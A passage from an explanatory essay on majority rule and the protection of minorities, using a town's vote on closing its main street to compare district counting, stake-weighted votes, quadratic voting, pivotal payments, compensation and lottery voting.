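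McGann illustrates the point with eight voters, who could be councillors dividing a budget. Three want to spend it mainly on roads, three on schools and two on parks. Under majority rule a budget needs five votes, so any two groups can pass one together, and the parks group is as useful a partner as either of the others. If a budget needs six votes, the roads and schools groups can pass one together, and nobody has a reason to bargain with the parks group. If it needs seven, all three groups must agree, and the old budget stays in force until they do.

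The two parks councillors benefit from majority rule because coalitions can shift. If the roads and schools groups shut them out, they can offer one of those groups a better deal. The forty residents cannot do this over the main street alone, because the only choice is whether to close it. They need 11 of the sixty to change sides, and might win them over by promising to support something else, such as longer library hours. A supporter of the closure gives up only 1 unit by switching, so the promise need not be worth much.

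Such trades depend on conditions that are often not met. The two sides need other issues to trade votes on, which a single referendum does not provide. Each side also has to be able to check that the other has kept its promise, which is possible when councillors vote in public but not when residents vote by secret ballot. And some of the sixty must be willing to deal. If they vote together on every issue because they share a religion or a language, the forty will never reach 51, whatever they offer. The group of five with two fixed blocs was such a case, and a veto served the smaller bloc better than majority rule did.

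Like James Madison, McGann relies on the hope that a large and varied society will not contain one lasting majority. He points out that parliaments in the Netherlands, Sweden, Norway and Denmark decide by majority with few outside checks, and that their governments tend to include or consult many parties. These countries show that majority rule is compatible with generous treatment of minorities, but they are weaker evidence that it causes such treatment, because they also have proportional elections, several political divisions that cut across one another, and other customs of sharing power.

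His other assumption, that people choose a rule without knowing what the existing arrangements will be, suits a constitution better than a single dispute. The pharmacist knows that the street is open, and a two-thirds rule protects her more reliably than a search for allies. Over a century, she could be less sure of that protection. A by-law that kept the street open to all vehicles might have been harmless when they were carts but become intolerable once lorries replaced them. A supermajority rule would still protect the by-law's wording, even though its effects had changed.

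Shifting coalitions may also help explain why losers obey. People who expect to win some later votes have a reason to accept defeat in this one. Novak thinks this is only part of the explanation, because minorities also accept the results of one-off votes, such as a national referendum on joining the European Union. She suggests that precedent and a wish to conform may also contribute, and says that researchers have hardly studied the question.

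### A majority of votes or a majority of districts

The town could count its votes as a whole or ward by ward, and the two methods can produce different winners. Wodak (2024), in *Which Majority Should Rule?*, gives an example with 55 voters in five equal districts, where 37 voters support Blue and 18 support Red. Blue and Red can be parties, candidates or the two answers in a referendum.

| | A | B | C | D | E | Total votes | Districts won |
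|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First map: Blue | 11 | 10 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 37 | 3 |
| First map: Red | 0 | 1 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 18 | 2 |
| Second map: Blue | 11 | 11 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 37 | 2 |
| Second map: Red | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 | 3 |

The maps differ only in that a Blue voter in district C and a Red voter in district B have swapped places. On the second map, Red wins most of the districts with a third of the votes. Political scientists call this an election inversion. In a large electorate, an option could win most districts with just over a quarter of the votes.

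Inversions happen in real elections. In Belize in 1993, the People's United Party won 51.2 per cent of the vote, but the United Democratic Party won 16 of the 29 districts. Together the two parties won 99.9 per cent of the vote, so a third party splitting the vote did not cause the result. In Australia, a constitutional referendum passes only if it wins a majority of votes both nationally and in most of the states. Five of the country's 45 referendums won a national majority but failed because they carried too few states.

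In Belize, the party with fewer votes took power, whereas in Australia a minority concentrated in the right states can block a change but cannot impose one. This makes the Australian rule a veto, so the arguments for and against supermajorities apply to it.

Wodak argues only that if the majority should rule, it must be the majority of all voters, because the usual reasons for majority rule concern how many people vote each way, not where they live. Counting by district violates anonymity, since two people changing places can reverse the outcome. It also leaves more people on the losing side, 37 instead of 18 on the second map. If votes are evidence about what is true, a district that splits 11 to 0 is much stronger evidence than one that splits 6 to 5, but counting by district gives them equal weight.

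Districts also raise questions that a simple count avoids, such as which districts to use. In the 2012 American presidential election, Barack Obama won, but Mitt Romney received the most votes in a majority of congressional districts. Anyone who thinks a majority of districts may rule must explain why states should count rather than congressional districts.

When districts differ in size, counting them all equally gives people in small districts more influence. New South Wales has about 16 times as many people as Tasmania, but each counts as one state in a referendum. If districts count in proportion to their population, an option can lose because it gains supporters. Suppose ten new Red voters move into district A on Wodak's second map and ten more into district B. Blue still wins both districts by 11 to 10, and because they now contain 42 of the 75 voters, Blue wins overall. Red won with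 18 votes before the new voters moved in, but now loses with 38 votes to Blue's 37.

Several philosophers and political scientists defend electoral majorities, meaning majorities of districts. Charles Beitz argues that a legislative election has no single contest in which to add up the votes, because each district chooses among its own candidates. Wodak answers that ballots usually list candidates' parties, and that many voters know little else about the candidates. He adds that if the contests really were separate, it would be hard to say that any majority of the people governed. Beitz's argument does not apply to a referendum, where everyone answers the same question.

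Niko Kolodny maintains that people have equal influence if their chances of affecting the result are equal before anyone knows how the others will vote. Equal districts pass this test because they give voters identical roles, in the sense that Bartholdi and colleagues describe. Wodak objects that real voters do not vote at random, and that a Blue supporter in a district that always votes Blue has almost no influence on who wins most districts. Which of them is right depends on whether equality concerns how the rules treat people or how much power people have in practice. Kolodny's test cannot settle whether to count by district or to count all the votes together, because both methods pass it.

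Robert Goodin and Kai Spiekermann offer a more modest defence, arguing that districts do little harm to a group's judgment. They calculate that if each of 1,001 voters is 55 per cent likely to be right, the majority of voters is right with probability 0.999. If the same voters are divided into 11 districts, the majority of districts is right with probability 0.995. But if voters met these assumptions, the two majorities would almost always agree, and inversions would be much rarer than they are. The party with fewer votes over the relevant elections controlled the US Senate in eight of the 15 Congresses after 1990.

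A legislature can keep districts, which give people a local representative, and still let the majority of voters rule. One method is to give extra seats to the party with the most votes. Wodak prefers to weight each representative's vote by the margin of victory. On the second map, each of the two Blue representatives would have about 1.7 votes and each of the three Red ones about 0.55, so Blue would win by 3.4 to 1.65.

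Federalism provides the best reason to count by district. States that joined a union as separate communities may have agreed to join only because the larger states could not outvote them on everything. Wodak accepts that this may be a good reason to limit majority rule, but denies that the result is another form of majority rule.

A town's wards have no such history, and counting by ward would be a poor way to protect the forty. Suppose the town has five wards of 20 people. If the forty all live in the two wards nearest the main street, they lose by three wards to two. If they live in the other three, in groups of 13, 13 and 14, they win. Their success depends on how they are spread across the town, however much they stand to lose.

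## Weighing what each person stands to gain or lose

Under majority rule, the main street closes by 60 votes to 40, although the sixty supporters gain 60 units in total and the forty opponents lose 120. With that split and that total gain, closing the street does more good than harm only if the opponents lose less than 1.5 units each on average. The ballots would be the same whether each opponent lost 0.1 units or 100, so a council that wants to know whether the loss is below 1.5 must find out about people's stakes in some other way.

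### Feelings, stakes and harms

People can feel strongly about a choice without having much at stake in it. In 2008, Californians voted by 52 to 48 per cent for Proposition 8, which banned same-sex marriage. Posner and Weyl (2015) point out in *Voting Squared* that many in the majority may have seen their moral or religious views vindicated, but that the ban did not otherwise affect them directly. A same-sex couple who wanted to marry lost the chance to do so. A devout supporter of the ban may have felt as strongly as that couple did, with far less at stake. A rule that counts stakes would give the couple more weight than the supporter, while one that counts only intensity of feeling would weigh them equally.

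People who lose a vote don't get the outcome they wanted, but they aren't always harmed. If the street stays open, the resident on the edge of town who hates cars is disappointed, but her life doesn't change. If it closes, the pharmacist loses customers. Keeping the street open can also harm people. A supporter of the closure whose child has asthma suffers from the traffic every day that the street stays open.

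### Power in proportion to stakes

In *Democracy and Proportionality*, Brighouse and Fleurbaey propose that people's power in any decision should be proportional to their stakes in it. They measure stakes by the effect on a person's flourishing, so feeling strongly does not entitle anyone to more power. Equal votes are a special case that suits national elections, where citizens have roughly comparable stakes. Elsewhere, they argue, unequal power is already normal. Shareholders vote in proportion to their shares, and towns let only their residents vote on local matters, which gives everyone else a weight of zero.

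One of Brighouse and Fleurbaey's arguments appeals to equal respect, which many people take to require equal votes. The philosopher Thomas Christiano, for example, reasons that equal consideration of people's interests requires giving them equal power over shared matters. Brighouse and Fleurbaey reply that this holds only if stakes are roughly equal. If stakes are very unequal, equal votes let people who hardly care about the result overrule people whose lives it changes. But equal votes are also a public sign that nobody ranks above anybody else. If the pharmacist were given three votes, some of her neighbours might wrongly take this to mean that she was wiser than they were. Brighouse and Fleurbaey reject John Stuart Mill's plan to give educated people extra votes, because knowing more does not give anyone a right to represent other people's interests.

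They also appeal to autonomy. A person has more control over her life if she alone decides what concerns only her, and so too if she has more say in whatever affects her most. If everyone had equal power over everything, people would have equal autonomy but very little of it, because everyone else would have a say in each person's life. This argument works better for a whole system of decisions than for one street, because across many decisions people can give up power over those that barely affect them in return for more power over those that affect them a lot. On the main street, the sixty lose whatever power the forty gain.

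### Why the weighted count finds the greater good

Their remaining argument is a theorem about consequences. Let I be a number that measures how well a person's interests fare under an option. The theorem first transforms it with a function f, which can make each extra unit count for less the better off a person already is. The social good of an option is the sum of f(I) over everyone. Each person's vote on closing the street gets the weight

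|f(I if closed) − f(I if open)|,

which is the size of the difference the choice makes to her. If everyone votes for the option that serves their interests better, the weighted majority picks the option with the greater social good. With two options, the proof is short.

1. Everyone who votes to close gains from closing. The total weight of the yes votes is therefore the sum of those people's gains in f(I).
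2. Everyone who votes to keep the street open would lose from closing, so the total weight of the no votes is the sum of their losses.
3. The street closes if the yes votes weigh more, which means that the gains minus the losses come to more than zero.
4. The gains minus the losses are the change in the sum of f(I) over the whole town. The street therefore closes exactly when closing it increases the social good.

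If f leaves the numbers as they are, the weighted vote keeps the street open, as before. Giving priority to the badly off can reverse this result. Suppose f is the square root, the supporters are poor, and the opponents are comfortable. Closing the street would raise each supporter's welfare from 4 units to 5 and lower each opponent's from 100 to 97. Each supporter's vote then weighs about 0.24 and each opponent's about 0.15. The weighted vote is 14.2 to 6.0 for closing the street, although doing so lowers total welfare by 60 units.

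Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that a council that knew how much each person had at stake would still need to hold a vote, because the weights show the size of a person's stake but not its direction. For example, a council may know that any change to the street matters three times as much to shopkeepers as to other people without knowing whether the shopkeepers expect to gain or lose trade. The weighted count also prevents the circular majorities that can arise with three options, provided the council works out new weights for each pair of options, because every vote then follows the same numerical ranking.

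The result depends on people correctly judging their own interests and voting for them. If a shopkeeper with three votes has misjudged how the closure would affect her trade, her mistake counts three times. Weighting also does not limit how much one person can lose. If the town had 121 supporters instead of sixty, the street would close by 121 votes to 120, and each of the forty opponents would still lose 3 units.

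### Rights as a matter of stakes

Constitutions usually protect individual rights by listing things that no majority may do. Brighouse and Fleurbaey think the same protection follows from proportionality. If a decision affects only one person, everyone else has a stake of zero and therefore no power over it. They put a person's thoughts, movements and physical safety in this category, along with group activities that affect nobody outside the group. Proportionality also limits rights, because when someone's conduct pollutes the air or harms other people, those people have a stake and should have some say.

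This works only if other people's disapproval does not count as a stake. Arrow's landowner objected to the religion of people on another continent, and if his distaste gave him a stake, millions like him could outvote the believers. Proportionality alone doesn't exclude such distaste. Excluding it requires a theory of which interests matter, and people who disagree about that theory will disagree about rights.

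Even with such a theory, the protection is weaker than a right normally is. In MacIver's example, the 49 per cent whom the bill would kill have by far the most at stake, so a weighted vote would defeat the bill. But if a bill would kill one person and slightly benefit each member of a vast population, the small gains could add up to more than the measured value of a life. Most people who believe in a right to life think that no number of small gains could justify the killing.

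### How far majority rule can miss

Computer scientists have studied how much welfare a voting rule can lose because ballots show only people's rankings. *Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, 2021) surveys the results. A rule's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best option's total welfare to that of the option the rule selects. Researchers often scale each person's utilities, which measure how good each option is for that person, so that they add up to 1. A resident who cares only about keeping the street open then has a utility of 1 for the open street and 0 for the closed street, while a nearly indifferent resident has about 1/2 for each.

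Suppose barely more than half of n residents vote to close the street. Each of them gives the closed street a utility of at least 1/2, so its total is at least n/4. The two options' totals add up to n, so the open street's total is at most 3n/4. The best option can therefore have at most three times the welfare of the winner. The ratio approaches 3 when the majority is almost indifferent and each member of the minority gives the open street 1 and the closed street 0. For a majority with a share α of the votes, the same reasoning gives a limit of (2 − α)/α, which is 7/3 for a 60–40 split.

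The street example is less extreme. The stakes stay in the ratio of 1 to 3 if each supporter gives the closed street 2/3 and the open street 1/3, and each opponent gives the closed street 0 and the open street 1. The closed street then has a total of 40 and the open street 60, which is 1.5 times as much.

The ratio can't exceed 3 because the scaling caps each person's stake at 1. A person the bill would kill and a person it would ruin financially could both score 1. Without the scaling, there would be no limit on the minority's stakes or on the ratio.

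A rule that decides partly by chance can do better in the worst case. Ebadian, Kahng and colleagues (2022) prove in *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting* that, with these scaled utilities, the best such rule reduces the distortion for two options from 3 to 3/2. When voters split 60–40, this rule gives the larger side about a 57 per cent chance of winning.

The worst case may also be rare. Gonczarowski, Kehne and colleagues (2023), in *The Distortion of Binomial Voting Defies Expectation*, assume that everyone's utilities are drawn independently from the same probability distribution. Each voter then has the same expected stake, d, whichever side she is on. If 60 people vote yes and 40 vote no, the expected gain from yes is 60d − 40d = 20d. Majority rule therefore maximises expected welfare, whatever the distribution. This is a good argument for majority rule when the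 ballots are the only information available. In the main street example, the council also knows that some opponents run shops there and others cannot walk far, so the two sides' expected stakes may differ.

Even rough information about how strongly voters feel helps. *Awareness of Voter Passion Greatly Improves the Distortion of Metric Social Choice* (2019) uses a model in which voters and options are points in space, and a voter's loss is her distance from the winning option. If ballots show only rankings, no rule that avoids randomness can guarantee a ratio below 3 in this model either. If ballots also show which voters are at least 2.4 times as far from the option they reject as from the one they prefer, counting those voters about 2.4 times as heavily lowers the guaranteed ratio to about 1.83.

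### Who measures the stakes

All these totals assume that one person's unit of welfare is comparable with another's. In discussing the problem of intense minorities in 1956, the political scientist Robert Dahl thought that people had to guess intelligently about such comparisons. A representative can hardly avoid guessing. In *Public Opinion, Political Representation, and Democratic Choice*, Zenz (2015) argues that a representative must balance public opinion against her own view of the common good, and that she cannot do this with rankings alone. If the public slightly prefers yes and she thinks no is far better, she needs to know the sizes of both differences. Otherwise she can only choose one of the two considerations to follow every time.

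Zenz proposes to estimate how strongly each person favours a policy from their choices between many pairs of policies, and then to adjust each person's scale for its average and spread. He concedes that the full method would probably require more than real surveys can provide. The adjustment also involves a moral choice. If every scale ends up with the same spread, a person whose life depends heavily on public policy counts no more than someone whom it barely affects. Scaling each person's utilities to add up to 1 has a similar effect.

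Brighouse and Fleurbaey would measure stakes by a theory of social justice, since any other measure could make the weighted vote work against justice. But the sixty and the forty may disagree about justice as well. If the majority appoints the people who measure the losses, its appointees may decide that the pharmacist's losses are small. A council could limit this danger by using facts anyone can check, such as whether a person has a disabled parking permit or a shop on the street. These categories would be crude, but each side could see how the council had applied them.

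Some people with a stake in a decision cannot speak for themselves. Children, for example, benefit from a safer street but have no vote. Brighouse and Fleurbaey would give such people's share of power to trustees. On the main political questions, they think the whole electorate should act for children, because parents have no special insight into children's long-term political interests.

### What stops people from exaggerating

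Residents asked to state their losses have a reason to exaggerate, as voters did in ancient Sparta. Posner and Weyl report that the Spartan assembly voted by shouting, while judges shut in a nearby house listened for the louder cry. A minority could win this way if it felt strongly or pretended to.

Charging for votes makes exaggeration expensive. Suppose five households on a side lane are deciding whether to close it. Three would each pay up to £10 to close it, while a café owner would pay up to £20 and a pharmacist up to £40 to keep it open. The closure is therefore worth £30 to its supporters and costs its opponents £60. If each household expects every extra vote to raise its chance of winning by 20 percentage points, an extra vote is worth £2 to a supporter, £4 to the café owner and £8 to the pharmacist. At £5 a vote, only the pharmacist buys any, so she decides alone. She would do so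 even if the other households' interests added up to more than hers.

Under quadratic voting, people buy votes, and the price in pounds is the square of the number bought. One vote costs £1, two cost £4 and three cost £9, so the second vote adds £3 and the third adds £5. People buy until the next vote would cost more than it is worth to them, and the organisers divide the money equally among everyone.

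| Household | Value of winning | Votes bought | Price | Refund | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of three supporters | £10 | 1 for | £1 | £4.60 | receives £3.60 |
| Café owner | £20 | 2 against | £4 | £4.60 | receives £0.60 |
| Pharmacist | £40 | 4 against | £16 | £4.60 | pays £11.40 |

The lane stays open by six votes to three, in proportion to the £60 and £30 at stake. Lalley and Weyl (2014), in *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting*, explain why the price must be the square of the number of votes bought. Only a squared price makes the cost of an extra vote rise in step with the number already bought, so that someone who values winning twice as much buys twice as many votes.

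This proportionality holds only if everyone thinks an extra vote is equally likely to change the result. Lalley and Weyl show that this is not strictly true. If opinion leans one way, someone with extreme views on the other side may find it worth buying enough votes to overturn the result alone. In a population of N people, the chance that such a person exists is only of the order of 1/N, and they prove that the expected loss of welfare shrinks towards zero as the group grows. Five households are too few for the theory to be reliable. Posner and Weyl cite simulations in which a few dozen people were enough, though they had founded a company to sell quadratic voting.

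### Paying for changing the result

Pivotal payments, also called Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payments after the economists who devised them, charge people only when they change the outcome. On the same lane, they work like this:

1. Each household states how much its preferred outcome is worth to it. If all are honest, the totals are £30 for closing and £60 against, so the lane stays open.
2. The organisers repeat the sum without each household in turn. Without the pharmacist, the totals would be £30 and £20, and the lane would close. Nobody else's absence would change the result.
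3. The pharmacist pays the net cost of her presence to the others, which is £30 − £20 = £10. The other households pay nothing.

Lying does not help a household that acts alone. The pharmacist's payment depends only on the other households' figures, so she would gain nothing by stating £4,000, and she would lose an outcome worth £40 to her by stating less than £10. A supporter who stated £50 instead of £10 could get the lane closed, but would have to pay £40 for something worth £10 to her.

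Two supporters could cheat together by each stating £100. The lane would then close by £210 to £60, and it would still close if either of them dropped out, so neither would have to pay. Casella and Sanchez (2017), in *Democracy and Intensity of Preferences*, list collusion among the known weaknesses of these payments. They add that the payments can bankrupt people and that some people may refuse to take part if the scheme has to balance its budget.

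### Evidence from California

Casella and Sanchez tested a simplified form of quadratic voting in which no one bought votes. They recruited 647 Californians online to vote on four propositions planned for the 2016 state ballot, and about half of the participants used this method. Each of these participants chose between four votes of weight 1, three of weight 1.2, two of weight 1.5 or a single vote of weight 2. Everyone also divided 100 points among the propositions to show how much each mattered to them.

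All four results were the same as under ordinary majority voting, although a proposition on immigration lost more narrowly under the quadratic scheme, by 124.6 to 124.4 instead of 136 to 130. To see what might happen in other electorates, Casella and Sanchez drew 10,000 random samples from their participants. The minority won at least one proposition in about 30 per cent of them. The quadratic scheme scored 98 on average and majority voting 94, on a scale from 0 for deciding at random to 100 for the best possible decisions, but the difference was not statistically significant.

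In 31 per cent of the samples where the minority won something, total welfare was lower than under majority voting. Participants also concentrated their votes too often, with 40 per cent choosing the single heavy vote when it was theoretically the best choice for 24 per cent. Because everyone had 100 points, the welfare measure treats them all as having the same total amount at stake, so the experiment provides little evidence about a town where one group has much more to lose overall.

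### Unequal wealth

When votes cost money, they measure what people are willing to pay, which depends on how much they have. A rich resident who would pay £40 to avoid a short detour would buy four times as many votes as a poor one who could spare only £10 to keep access to the street. Posner and Weyl argue that quadratic voting would still produce fairer results than existing systems. But in their own estimate for Proposition 8, they assume that the average same-sex couple would pay $100,000 for the right to marry, partly because such couples are richer than average. By that reasoning, the right would have counted for less if the couples had been poor.

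Giving everyone the same number of artificial credits removes this advantage. *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting* (2024) studies a version in which voters spread a fixed budget over several issues. Credits measure how much people care only when they could spend them on something else. If the street were the only issue, people would have no reason to save credits, so everyone would spend them all and have the same number of votes, and the result would be majority rule again.

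### Paying the losers

If the winners gain more than the losers lose, they can sometimes compensate the losers enough to end the conflict. Suppose each of the forty opponents stood to lose only 1.2 units, for a total of 48, and that people could transfer welfare as easily as money. Each of the sixty supporters could then give up 0.9 of the 1 unit they gain, for a total of 54. Each opponent would receive 1.35 and end up 0.15 better off, and each supporter would still be 0.1 better off, so everyone would have a reason to vote yes.

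With the original stakes, the supporters cannot afford to compensate the opponents, but the opponents could pay the supporters to keep the street open. If each of the forty opponents paid 2.25 units, each of the sixty supporters would receive 1.5, more than they would gain from the closure, and the opponents would lose less than if the street closed. But residents who cannot walk far would then be paying their neighbours for continued access to the shops. If such payments became normal, people might also propose harmful changes to be paid to drop them.

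Economists sometimes use the Kaldor–Hicks test, which approves of a change if the winners could compensate the losers, whether or not they do. In the first example, the supporters could compensate the opponents because the total gain is larger than the total loss. But if nobody pays, each opponent is still 1.2 units worse off.

Even real payments may not fully compensate the people who lose. Money can replace a café's lost takings more easily than a disabled resident's independence, and no payment would compensate the people whom MacIver's bill would kill. A compensation fund also gives people a reason to exaggerate their losses, unless it pays on evidence such as a shop's accounts. The refund in quadratic voting avoids that problem by paying everyone the same amount, but it covers only part of most losses. On the lane, each supporter would have gained £10 from the closure and receives £3.60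 instead. Posner and Weyl accept this shortfall because they think full compensation is impractical.

Winning later votes doesn't always make up for losing one. Posner and Weyl imagine a series of projects that each give 100 to each of two groups and take 300 from a third. A majority would approve every project. If the three groups took turns losing, each would be 100 worse off after three projects.

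## Giving each side a chance by lottery

A council that cannot compensate the forty residents who oppose closing the main street could give them a chance of winning instead. In lottery voting, every resident votes, an official draws one ballot at random, and that ballot decides. With sixty ballots for closing the street and forty against, the forty have a 40 per cent chance of keeping it open. In *Democracy, Political Equality, and Majority Rule*, Saunders (2010) uses this procedure to challenge the belief that anyone who favours democracy and equality must also favour majority rule.

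### Saunders's argument

The argument has six steps.

1. A group is democratic if its decisions respond appropriately to its members' expressed wishes.
2. Its members are political equals if they have equal influence over decisions, or an equal chance of influence.
3. Lottery voting responds to wishes, because each extra vote for an option raises its chance of winning.
4. Lottery voting treats members as equals, because every ballot has the same chance of coming out. On the main street, that chance is one in a hundred.
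5. Lottery voting is not majority rule, because the ballot may come from the smaller side.
6. A group can therefore have both democracy and political equality without majority rule.

Step 3 makes lottery voting different from a coin toss, which would give closing a 50 per cent chance whether sixty residents wanted it or ninety-nine. Under step 4, everyone has the same chance of deciding the matter, but a supporter of closing has a 60 per cent chance of getting her way and an opponent has a 40 per cent chance.

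A critic is most likely to attack the word "chance" in step 2. Once the official has drawn a ballot, one resident's vote settles the question and the other ninety-nine votes have no effect. A critic who thinks a decision responds to people's wishes only if it would change when enough of them changed their minds will say that lottery voting merely adjusts the odds. But majority rule can give people even less influence, because a bloc with a fixed majority leaves everyone else with none. Saunders mentions the European Economic Community of 1958, whose system of weighted votes gave Luxembourg no power.

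The argument shows only that majority rule needs a defence of its own. Saunders recommends lottery voting for a narrower set of cases, where a persistent minority knows before each vote that it will lose. He thinks majority rule may well be better where majorities shift from issue to issue, because a lottery would often satisfy fewer people.

### Arguments for majority rule

Saunders tests lottery voting against six arguments for majority rule from a survey by the philosopher Mathias Risse. One is that letting the smaller side win would reward insincere votes, but in a lottery each vote still raises the chance that the option it supports will win. Another is May's theorem, which applies only to rules that don't use chance. Lottery voting favours no voter or option and responds to every extra vote, and Saunders thinks these properties are most of what makes May's conditions attractive.

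Condorcet's jury theorem is a stronger argument for majority rule. If each of 101 residents has a 60 per cent chance of judging correctly whether trade will fall, the majority is right about 98 per cent of the time, while a randomly drawn ballot is right only 60 per cent of the time. Saunders answers that the theorem does not cover conflicts of interest, and he accepts that lotteries suit those better than disputes about facts. A council would therefore need to know which kind of disagreement it faced before choosing a procedure, and the dispute over the main street involves both.

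Majority rule also lets the largest number of people live under decisions they chose. Saunders imagines five people who disagree with three others on eight decisions in a row. If the five always win, people get their way 40 times in total, but the three never do. If the five win five times and the three win three times, the total falls to 34, but everyone gets their way sometimes. Whether the second outcome is better depends on how much total satisfaction one would give up for a fairer distribution.

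The two remaining arguments for majority rule concern respect and compromise. Counting votes settles a dispute without declaring the losers mistaken, and it encourages people to make arguments with broad appeal. Lottery voting does both, and it also gives the sixty a reason to keep talking to the forty, because only a unanimous vote guarantees victory. Majority rule is also supposed to pull parties towards the middle, but this helps only when a middle option exists. If a project is useless unless fully funded, for example, both sides may prefer a chance of full funding to a small budget.

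Some critics object that a lottery can ignore the outcome of a debate. If discussion moves an evenly divided town to 75–25, the side that persuaded more people may still lose the draw. Saunders responds with the example of a town that moves from 90–10 to 60–40. The minority was more persuasive but still loses under majority rule, while the lottery raises its chance of winning from 10 to 40 per cent.

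### Whether numbers count

The case for proportional chances draws on a dispute about rescue. Taurek (1977), in *Should the Numbers Count?*, imagines a person with a limited supply of a life-saving drug. One man, David, needs all of it, and five other people need a fifth each. Most people think the owner of the drug must save the five. Taurek denies this and says he would toss a coin, which gives each of the six a 50 per cent chance.

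One of Taurek's arguments starts from what people may do for themselves or their friends. Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, reconstructs a version in which a rescuer can save either one stranger's life or another stranger's arm. The first premise is that the arm's owner, if the choice were his, would be allowed to save his arm. The second is that what the rescuer ought to do must be the same as what the arm's owner ought to do. The conclusion is that the rescuer has no duty to save the life. Parfit questions the second premise, since a person may have a special permission to protect his own arm, and a bystander with nothing to lose may not share it.

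Taurek also argues that losses to different people do not add up to a larger loss that anyone suffers. Each of the five would lose one life, as David would, and nobody would lose five. John T. Sanders explains that, on this view, tossing a coin acknowledges that each person has the same amount to lose, and would be right even with ten billion people on the other side.

The philosophers Thomas Scanlon and Frances Kamm reply that an extra person must make a difference. Suppose a rescuer can save either Ann or Bob, and tosses a coin. Then Cara turns up beside Bob, so the rescuer can now save either Ann or both Bob and Cara. If the rescuer still decides by tossing a coin, Cara's presence has made no difference, and she can reasonably object. Scanlon concludes that the rescuer should save Bob and Cara.

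Cara's objection rules out the coin toss but not a weighted lottery. If Bob and Cara's side has a two-thirds chance, her arrival has made a difference without deciding the outcome. Scanlon's conclusion also requires that Ann's claim and Bob's cancel out, leaving Cara's unopposed. Defenders of weighted lotteries deny that Ann's claim disappears when someone else has an equal one. Lawlor (2006), in *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities*, likewise denies that we must choose between saying that numbers always decide and saying that they never matter.

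*Don't Count on Taurek* develops a further objection, that ignoring numbers leads to inconsistent choices. For example, someone might be indifferent between saving Ann and saving Bob, and also between saving Ann and saving both Bob and Cara. She should then be indifferent between saving Bob alone and saving both Bob and Cara, but nobody is. A follower of Taurek could answer that tossing a coin expresses equal concern for people without implying that the outcomes are equally good.

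John Broome's account of fairness supports weighted chances more directly. He holds that fairness requires satisfying people's claims in proportion to their strength. When people claim something indivisible, a proportional chance of getting it may be the nearest substitute. Saunders applies this to voting. He imagines a society in which three-quarters of the people care only about economy and one-quarter care about beauty. If four decisions each set economy against beauty, majority rule gives the first group all four. On average, coin tosses would give the second group two, which is more than its share, and lottery voting would give it one.

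### From rescues to policies

In the rescue cases, everyone stands to lose the same thing. On the main street, an opponent's stake is three times a supporter's. If claims follow stakes, then under Broome's principle each opponent would get three ballots and each supporter one, and the chance of closing would fall from 60 per cent to one in three. Saunders notes that lottery voting can accommodate such weights, although the council would again have to measure the stakes.

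Unlike people waiting for rescue, voters also express a judgment, and Saunders thinks they want it to count, whatever the outcome. He considers a weighted lottery more reasonable in politics than in a rescue partly for this reason, and partly because it is often unclear that the majority's option is better overall. In a rescue, it is much harder to doubt that one death is better than five.

People can also agree on a policy in advance. Taurek discussed an island rescue in which the inhabitants have bought the boat together and have a policy for using it. Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021), a set of course notes, describes a captain who heads for the end of the island with more people on it, because everyone would have wanted that before they knew how it would affect them. Suppose sixty of a hundred islanders are at one end. If each islander was equally likely to be in any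 of the hundred positions, the captain's policy gives each a 60 per cent chance of rescue, compared with 52 per cent for a proportional lottery and 50 per cent for a coin toss. Everyone then has reason to agree to the captain's policy, and Taurek can accept it without conceding that numbers count in themselves. But islanders who have always lived at the less crowded end know where they will be, so they have no such reason, and a persistent minority is in the same position.

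### The cost on the main street

A lottery would either close the street, for a loss of 60 units, or leave it open, with no change. The expected total, which weights each result by its probability, is 0.6 × (−60) + 0.4 × 0 = −36. Sixty residents have a 60 per cent chance of getting their way and forty have a 40 per cent chance, so the average chance is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52.

| Rule | Chance the street closes | Expected total | Average chance of getting one's way |
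|---|---|---|---|
| Majority rule | 100% | −60 | 60% |
| Lottery voting | 60% | −36 | 52% |
| Coin toss | 50% | −30 | 50% |
| Lottery, three ballots per opponent | 33% | −20 | 47% |
| Majority rule, three votes per opponent | 0% | 0 | 40% |

The lottery loses less welfare than majority rule here only because the majority's choice is the harmful one. If every resident had a stake of 1, majority rule would gain 20 units and the lottery an expected 12. A lottery's expected total always lies between the totals of the two options, so a council that knew which option was better would do best to choose it. A council that knows only the ballots can use the lottery as insurance against a harmful majority choice. If each person's utilities are scaled to add up to 1, the best option's welfare is at most about 1.52 times the expected welfare of lottery voting, and at most 3 times the welfare of majority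 rule.

People who do not yet know which side they will be on may still prefer majority rule. In the group of five independent voters, majority rule gave each a 69 per cent chance of getting her way. Lottery voting gives her a 60 per cent chance, because she has a one-in-five chance of deciding and otherwise an even chance of agreeing with whoever does. *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025) shows more generally that, for any random rule that meets a weak condition of robustness, there is some pattern of preferences under which a rule without chance would be better for some people and worse for nobody.

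When fixed blocs of three and two vote independently of each other, lottery voting raises the smaller bloc's chance of getting its way from 50 per cent under majority rule to 70, and lowers the larger bloc's from 100 to 80. A group with 40 per cent of the votes still has about an 8 per cent chance of losing five draws in a row. Saunders accepts this because the group enters the sixth vote with a real chance of winning.

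### Monstrous options and irreversible choices

MacIver's bill to kill 49 per cent of the population is certain to pass under majority rule and has a 51 per cent chance of passing under lottery voting. If only 10 per cent supported such a bill, majority rule would defeat it, but lottery voting would give it a one in ten chance of passing. That risk is unacceptable even though it is proportional to the bill's share of the votes.

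Saunders replies that such a policy is wrong because it is unjust, however many people vote for it, and that courts should remove it from the ballot under either system. The reply is correct, but courts would have more to do under a lottery, because one ballot may be enough to pass an atrocity they fail to block, which under majority rule would still need half the voters. Saunders also suggests giving no chance to options with less than, say, 10 per cent of the vote, which would stop a handful of fanatics but not a faction of 15 per cent. He also hopes that people would vote more responsibly if any ballot might decide the outcome, since some votes for extremists are protests by people who expect to lose. But he reports Clare Chambers's objection that groups have less reason to moderate their demands when they might win everything.

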